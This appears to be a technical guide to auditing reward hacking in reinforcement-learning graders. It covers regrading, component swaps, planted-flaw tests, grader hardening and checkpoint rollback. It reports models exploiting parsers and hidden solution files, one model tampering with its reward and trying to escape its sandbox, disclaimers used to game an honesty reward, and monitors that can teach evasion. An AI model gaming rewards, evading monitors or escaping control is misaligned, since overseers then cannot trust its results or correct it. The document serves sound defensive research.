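When rewards jump for a parser, prompt style or behaviour, a reward hack is only one possible explanation. The model may have learned the tasks, the reference check may be wrong about the answers, or the fault may lie in another component that usually runs alongside the suspected one. An auditor can test most of these explanations on saved outputs, without further training, before changing a grader that 40 environments depend on.

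### Regrading two samples

In the 40-environment run, the pass rate on answers that the suspect parser reads rose from 40% to 80%, so 3,200 of the 4,000 answers it reads in each logging window now earn a reward. The auditor randomly draws 50 of those 3,200, each from a different prompt, and runs the reference check on them. The prompts must differ because several attempts at one prompt aren't independent evidence.

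The auditor then matches each of the 50 with a rewarded rollout from the same environment and window whose answer went through a different parser. The two prompts should also have had similar pass rates early in training. The auditor uses this second sample to measure the background failure rate, since the reference check makes mistakes and other components also have flaws.

Suppose 31 of the 50 rollouts in the stratum (62%) fail the reference check, compared with 3 of the 50 outside it (6%). The difference is 56 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. If about three had failed in each sample, the jump would probably be real learning. If about 30 had failed in each, the flaw would be in something both groups share, or in the reference check itself.

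The sample also lets the auditor estimate the model's true pass rate on this parser's tasks. If 38% of the rewarded answers are right, that rate is about 0.38 × 80% = 30%, compared with roughly 40% before the jump. With 50 rollouts, the true figure could be anywhere from 21% to 42%, so the auditor can't yet say that the model has got worse at the tasks, but the 40-point improvement on the chart is almost certainly false.

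Someone should read the 34 failures from both samples, because a correct answer can fail a reference check. The failures should preferably be shuffled together so that the reader doesn't know which parser handled each one. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 873 programming solutions that had passed their tests and ran each solution and its official fix on the same inputs. On inputs that the task described, 169 solutions gave a different result from the official fix. A language model reviewed these and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the solution followed the task description more closely than the official fix did.

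### Replacing one component at a time

The regrading shows that wrong answers are earning rewards, but it doesn't identify the component at fault. To identify it, the auditor rescores the same 50 outputs with one component replaced and the rest of the grader unchanged.

The auditor should run the unmodified grader first. If it no longer gives the original rewards, something has changed since training, perhaps a sandbox image or a judge model that another company hosts, and the auditor has to restore the old version before testing replacements. In this example, the judge rechecks answers that the comparison function rejects.

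| Grader used for rescoring | Still rewarded, of the 31 that failed the reference check | Still rewarded, of the 19 that passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 19 |
| New parser | 0 | 18 |
| New comparison function | 31 | 19 |
| New judge | 31 | 19 |

Replacing only the parser removes every false reward, so the parser is at fault. But the replacement also removes the reward from one correct answer, so the new parser isn't ready to use as the repair. That answer should become a test case for the final parser.

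The results are less tidy when two components are involved. For components A and B, the pattern of rewards indicates how the flaw works:

| Cause of the false reward | Replace A | Replace B | Replace both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Reward disappears | Reward stays | Reward disappears |
| A and B are both necessary | Reward disappears | Reward disappears | Reward disappears |
| Either A or B is enough | Reward stays | Reward stays | Reward disappears |
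| Neither | Reward stays | Reward stays | Reward stays |

A chain of graders can easily produce the third pattern. Suppose both the parser and the judge are too lenient. If the auditor replaces only the parser, the comparison function rejects the wrong answer, but the judge then accepts it. Replacing only the judge doesn't remove the reward either, because the old parser still gets the answer accepted before the judge sees it. If no single replacement removes the reward, the auditor should try pairs. A grader with six components has 15 pairs, few enough to test on 50 saved outputs.

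The auditor can also cross-check the result in the opposite direction, by starting with a trusted grader and inserting one suspect component at a time to see which one brings the false rewards back. Arunkumar and colleagues built their experiments on access policies this way, using seven defective graders that each corrupted a single stage of an exact grader. When either of two components is enough to cause the false reward, inserting each one separately reveals both.

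If the reward persists after every replacement, several causes are still possible. The new component may have the same flaw as the old one, which is likely if the developer adapted it from the same code. The stored answer may be wrong, or the test suite may lack the test that would have caught the error. The reference check could also be mistaken.

The model may also have copied a correct solution. Rescoring can't detect this, because a copied solution works as well as an original one. The auditor has to rerun the attempts in a repaired sandbox, as OpenHands did for Commit0.

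Saved outputs sometimes already contain pairs of answers that serve as a replacement test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a coding model's developers looked for identical or closely similar patches that had received different grades. If two answers differ only in the layout of the last line and only one earns a reward, the parser is an obvious component to check.

### How far to trust an automated verdict

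A language model could read the failures, write a repair and confirm that it works. Rajan tested the last two steps on SWE-bench Verified. In 11 of 49 tasks, the attacks had found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix, and the repair experiment covered eight of those tasks. One language model wrote new tests to block the bad patches, and another judged whether each test did so.

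A useful test has to pass the correct fix and fail the bad patch, which is easy to check by running it on both. The judge declared 92 tests successful, and running them settled 61 cases. The judge was wrong on 30 of the 61, because 14 tests failed the correct fix and 16 passed both patches. When Rajan automatically discarded tests that failed the correct fix, the judge was still wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts.

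The errors were worse at the level of whole tasks. In the run without this filter, the judge marked 7 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. The first version of Rajan's paper, which relied on the judge's verdicts, reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired.

Finding hacks needs the same caution. When the attacking model had no access to the correct fix, 28 of the 91 patches it submitted as test-passing exploits were actually correct fixes. It had described one of them as a "minimal true fix". Including these patches in a pass rate for attempted hacks would make the grader look weaker than it is.

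Running the code can also go wrong without producing an error message. Rajan's repair software had been reading its targets from a results file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 targets weren't the patches that Rajan had confirmed as exploits. Another script dropped the parts of a patch that didn't fit and tested the rest.

These results come from eight tasks and one family of language models, so 30 in 61 isn't a general error rate for judges. But they do justify using a judge to choose which outputs to examine first, and using execution to decide every case where that is possible. For tasks with nothing to execute, such as essays, people can grade a sample to measure the judge's error rate on that kind of task.

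### Planting flaws to test the monitoring

A developer who has confirmed one hack still doesn't know how many others the monitoring has missed. The direct way to find out is to plant flaws and see which ones the auditors discover. For this to work, software has to record every use of a planted flaw, so that nobody needs to judge afterwards whether the model hacked.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built such flaws into a collection of text games. They gave the model a small file system that contained, for example, the solution to the puzzle or the game's source code with a bug in it. The software flagged each time a model read the solution or exploited the bug. On average, the 12 models exploited the bug in 35% of attempts and read the hidden solution in 13%.

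Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) later applied the method to realistic tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They wrote a script that adds a folder with the official solution and the hidden tests to any task in a standard format, and used it on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. File-system monitors log each time an agent opens these files. Because the script needs no changes for individual tasks, it can plant the same flaw across many environments at once.

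Both studies measure how often models hack but don't test whether an auditor would have noticed. A developer could adapt the method to test this. Someone outside the audit team would copy the training run and plant 20 flaws in the copy, each affecting a small part of many environments. The set should include flaws in parser branches, judge prompts, sandbox images and prompt styles. The auditors would then work as usual, without seeing the list of flaws.

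Suppose the model exploits 16 of the 20 flaws and the auditors find 10 of those. The detection rate is

detection rate = flaws found / flaws the model exploited = 10 / 16 = 62.5%

The four unused flaws don't count, because they left nothing in the rewards to find. With only 16 flaws, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 82%. A breakdown by hack size would be more informative than the total. For example, the auditors might have found eight of the nine hacks that affected over 5% of rollouts but only two of the seven smaller ones. The automatic log also records when each hack began, so the developer can measure how long the auditors took to notice it.

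The result will probably be too optimistic, because people tend to plant the kinds of flaws they already know about. The choice of flaws can also change how models compare. Among four models that the Terminal-Bench researchers also ran on ImpossibleBench, GLM-5.2 exploited the planted files most often but hacked the impossible tasks least often. Roth and colleagues describe their flags as "sound but not complete", since every flag marks a real use of a planted file but a model can also hack in ways that they didn't plant.

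The developer should discard the copied run after the test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic saw nothing as severe in the same model before this training.

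### Two patches that removed the same number of errors

An audit may reveal more flaws than a developer can repair at once. Li and colleagues found that ranking flaws by the number of wrong answers they accept can be seriously misleading. They tested two repairs in their 64-prompt multiplication task.

In this experiment, the grader accepted two wrong strings on each of 64 prompts. One string was the same on every prompt, and the other differed from prompt to prompt. The starting model's training had included examples of both, so it could already produce either one. The researchers compared two patches. The universal patch made the grader reject the shared string, and the idiosyncratic patch made it reject all the prompt-specific ones. Each patch removed 64 accepted pairs of a prompt and a wrong answer, so an audit that counted errors would have rated them equally.

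They trained from the same starting checkpoint with each patch and repeated the comparison with ten random seeds. At a learning rate of 0.001, true accuracy ended at 98.7% with the universal patch and 90.9% with the idiosyncratic patch, a gap of 8 percentage points. At a learning rate of 0.003, the gap was 38 points (95% interval 22 to 55), and the universal patch did better in nine of the ten seeds. The grader's reward stayed at 0.973 or above in every condition, so the training curves did not show that one of the repairs had left the more harmful flaw in place.

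Sharing weights between prompts explains most of the gap at the higher learning rate but perhaps little of the gap at the lower one. When each prompt had its own parameters, the universal patch still did better by 6 points, because the starting model was not equally likely to give the two kinds of wrong answer. If the effects add up, sharing accounts for the other 32 points at the higher rate and about 2 points at the lower rate, and those 2 points could be chance.

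A developer with limited time should therefore usually repair a shared parser before an equal number of scattered errors in individual test suites. An exception would be a shared flaw that the model never exploits. An auditor can check for this by sampling from the current checkpoint. The size of the advantage in a real training run is unknown.

### Hardening a grader against the next hack

After one flaw is repaired, a model may just find another. To measure how common such flaws are, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first asked three leading models to pass 1,860 terminal tasks by any shortcut they could find, without seeing the graders' code. A language-model judge confirmed hacks in 409 tasks (22%). People checked the first 49 of these and found no false alarms.

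The models were told to cheat, so the 22% describes what the graders allow, not how often a model in training would hack. Such figures also depend on the attacking model. In Rajan's study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the share of hackable tasks from 22% to an average of 58%.

Zeng and colleagues' repair method first moves the grader into a separate sandbox. It copies across only the files that the task is supposed to produce, so an agent can no longer interfere with the tests or the software that runs them. Then, in a loop, a model acting as a hacker reads the grader's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. When it succeeds, a second model proposes a repair to either the grader or the list of files that may be copied into its sandbox.

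A repair must pass three checks before the loop accepts it. A reviewer model must confirm that the repair hasn't weakened the tests or changed the task, the new grader must accept a stored collection of legitimate solutions, and another model must solve the task from scratch. The hacker then attacks the repaired grader for up to 15 rounds.

The models that repaired the graders were weaker than the ones that later tested the repairs. The table shows the share of attempts that earned the reward, with three attempts per task. The attackers in these tests had no hints and couldn't see the grader's code.

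| Tasks | Model used for testing | Successful hacks, before and after | Honest attempts that passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% to 7.8% | 90.5% to 92.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% to 12.1% | 93.1% to 91.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% to 8.2% | 80.7% to 79.1% |
| KernelBench (53) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% to 0% | 95.6% to 96.9% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% to 0% | 98.7% to 98.1% |
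| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% to 1.9% | 92.5% to 90.6% |
| SETA (155) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0% to 20.2% | 94.2% to 90.3% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1% to 35.1% | 95.3% to 90.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% to 27.5% | 92.5% to 84.5% |

The repairs did little harm to honest attempts on Terminal-Bench and KernelBench. On SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, the share of honest attempts that passed fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. The researchers counted an honest attempt as a pass whenever it earned the reward, so some of the lost passes may have been incorrect solutions that the old graders accepted. Others may be correct solutions that the new graders wrongly reject. Only a reference check on the affected attempts could distinguish the two.

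The hardened graders were much weaker against an attacker that could read their code. Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 63% of such attempts on Terminal-Bench, down from 99%. A model in training normally can't read the grader, but it makes far more attempts than the three per task in this test. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet used hardened graders in reinforcement learning, so the effect on a trained model hasn't been measured.

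### When a shared repair rejects correct work

The checks on legitimate solutions were essential. Without any of them, 71% of Claude Opus 5's honest attempts on Terminal-Bench passed, compared with 91% under the full method. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have blocked a new one, which needed a file the repair no longer copied to the grader. Having a model solve the task from scratch exposed the problem.

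An earlier version of the method shows how such a mistake can spread through shared code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, the researchers repaired 100 KernelBench tasks that share a test harness, and let fixes from one task carry over to the others. To save time, they checked each repair only against the official solutions. None of those solutions used the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, although the task instructions recommended it. Some repairs blocked that function and still passed the checks.

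After eight rounds, the harness rejected every hack in the researchers' test set, but it also rejected every legitimate solution. At round 11, the model writing the repairs happened to test a repair with the missing function and narrowed the faulty defence, which raised the pass rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions to 94%. In the next two rounds, the repair model imported the faulty version again from other tasks, and the pass rate returned to zero.

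The researchers could track these changes because they generated the hacks and honest solutions once and scored the same saved programs with every version of the harness. The comparison also showed that a low rate of successful hacks can be misleading. At round five, the harness blocked every hack that Gemini attempted without hints. When the researchers relaxed the harness's excessive restrictions, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions passed, but so did 61% of those hacks. Three rounds later, the relaxed harness blocked the hacks and still accepted 98% of the honest solutions.

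If a repair can't be exact, some false rejections are probably better than continued false acceptances. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how much true reward a model lost as its grader became worse at ranking answers. The loss grew 2.3 times as fast for graders that were too generous as for those that were too strict. This result comes from four graders on one kind of task, and it wouldn't justify a repair that rejects a whole method of solving a problem.

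### Patch and continue, or go back

After fixing the parser, the developer still has a model that learned to exploit it. The option that uses the fewest resources is to continue training with the fixed parser. The hack now gets no reward, so attempts that use it get a negative advantage when other attempts at the same prompt succeed.

That condition fails if every attempt at a prompt uses the hack, because the repaired grader then gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose 5% of attempts still avoid the hack and half of those succeed. With 16 attempts per prompt, only 1 − 0.975¹⁶ ≈ 33% of the groups will contain a success. In the parser example, about 30% of attempts are still correct. If they are spread evenly over the prompts, nearly every group will contain a correct attempt, so continuing is reasonable.

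A developer can also correct rewards directly while the permanent repair is under way. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a judge looked for hacks among submissions that had passed the tests, and the software gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero. Leaving a hack out of the update has a weaker effect than giving it a reward of zero. The table shows the advantages, r − μ, for a group with one honest success, one hack and two failures.

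| Treatment of the hack | Honest success | Hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward of 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Leave it out of the group | +0.67 | None | −0.33 |
| Change the reward to 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Such corrections need information from outside the original grader. Moya and colleagues prove that no adjustment based on the training record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Labels from an audit of some accepted answers can overcome this limit. In their test with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, until a correction based on such labels reversed the trend. But penalising hacks that a monitor detects can also reward a model for hiding them. Anthropic says it modified a monitor for its training environments to avoid encouraging evasion.

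Returning to an earlier checkpoint takes more computing time but removes what the model learned from the hack. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic traced the habit to environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer, so the style of those prompts had affected behaviour well outside those environments. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a checkpoint saved before either habit appeared.

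Running the reference check on several saved checkpoints is a better guide to how far back to go than the date when someone noticed the hack. If the parser's reward gap is 3 points at step 100, 4 at step 200, 21 at step 300 and 50 at step 400, the developer should return to step 200. Going back won't help if the starting model already used the hack, and the model would probably learn it again unless the developer repaired the parser.

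Neither Li and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues measured how well a model unlearns a hack after its grader is repaired, so the developer has to decide from the run itself whether to continue training or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Continuing makes sense if honest successes are still common and the behaviour appears only where it used to be rewarded. Going back makes more sense if the behaviour has spread to tasks where it was never rewarded, as with the reviewer notes, or if the model has started to hack other graders. If the choice isn't clear, the developer could train briefly from both checkpoints with the repaired grader and compare the results on the reference check.

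### Cleaning the data for later models

Either choice leaves the hacked outputs in storage, and they may end up in another model's training data, as the creature words did with GPT-5.5. The simplest way to filter them out is to rescore saved outputs with the repaired grader and remove those that no longer pass.

A filter that catches most of the hacked outputs may still leave enough of them to cause hacking. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 saved outputs contain the hack and the filter catches 90% of them. The 100 it misses make up 1.1% of the remaining 9,100 outputs, close to the 1.2% that was enough to seed hacking in two of the *Countdown-Code* models. Where clean data is plentiful, it is safer to discard everything the suspect component scored after the hack began.

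Public datasets need the same check. Rajan found 324 wrong fixes that had passed their tests among the 5,016 trajectories used to train one open coding model. For 290 of them, Rajan's software produced a new test that accepts the correct fix and rejects the wrong one. Language models made the final decisions about which fixes were wrong, without human labels. Most of these errors are specific to one task, so they may be less likely to teach a general hack than the loophole in *Countdown-Code*, which worked on every puzzle.

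### Rechecking every environment that uses the component

The component log shows which environments need a recheck, but it may miss those whose authors copied and modified the parser. Searching the code for the faulty function should find most of these.

The developer can then rescore one window of saved outputs from each environment with the old and new parsers. In the 40-environment run, the suspect parser reads 100 of each environment's 1,000 answers and rewards 80 of them. If 62% of those rewards are false, the repair should remove about 50 passes per environment, lowering each pass rate from 44% to about 39%. If an environment's pass rate falls to 30%, the new parser is probably rejecting correct answers too, perhaps because the prompts specify a format it can't read. If the pass rate doesn't fall, the environment may still be using the old parser.

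Each environment also needs its own set of known correct solutions, written in as many ways as possible. The new parser should accept all of them. The charts should mark the date of the repair, since a fall in reward on that day doesn't mean the model has got worse.

People can undo this work by overruling the checks. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. It required a new certification for each repaired environment before reusing it in training. The company later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

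Finally, the developer should repeat the reference check after the model has trained on the repaired component for a while. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, explains that training moves a model towards whatever its grader still gets wrong, so a single correction doesn't last. It recommends scoring the rollouts at each checkpoint with both the training grader and a panel of graders the model has never trained against. A reference check that has supplied corrections during training no longer belongs on that panel, so the developer will need a new one.
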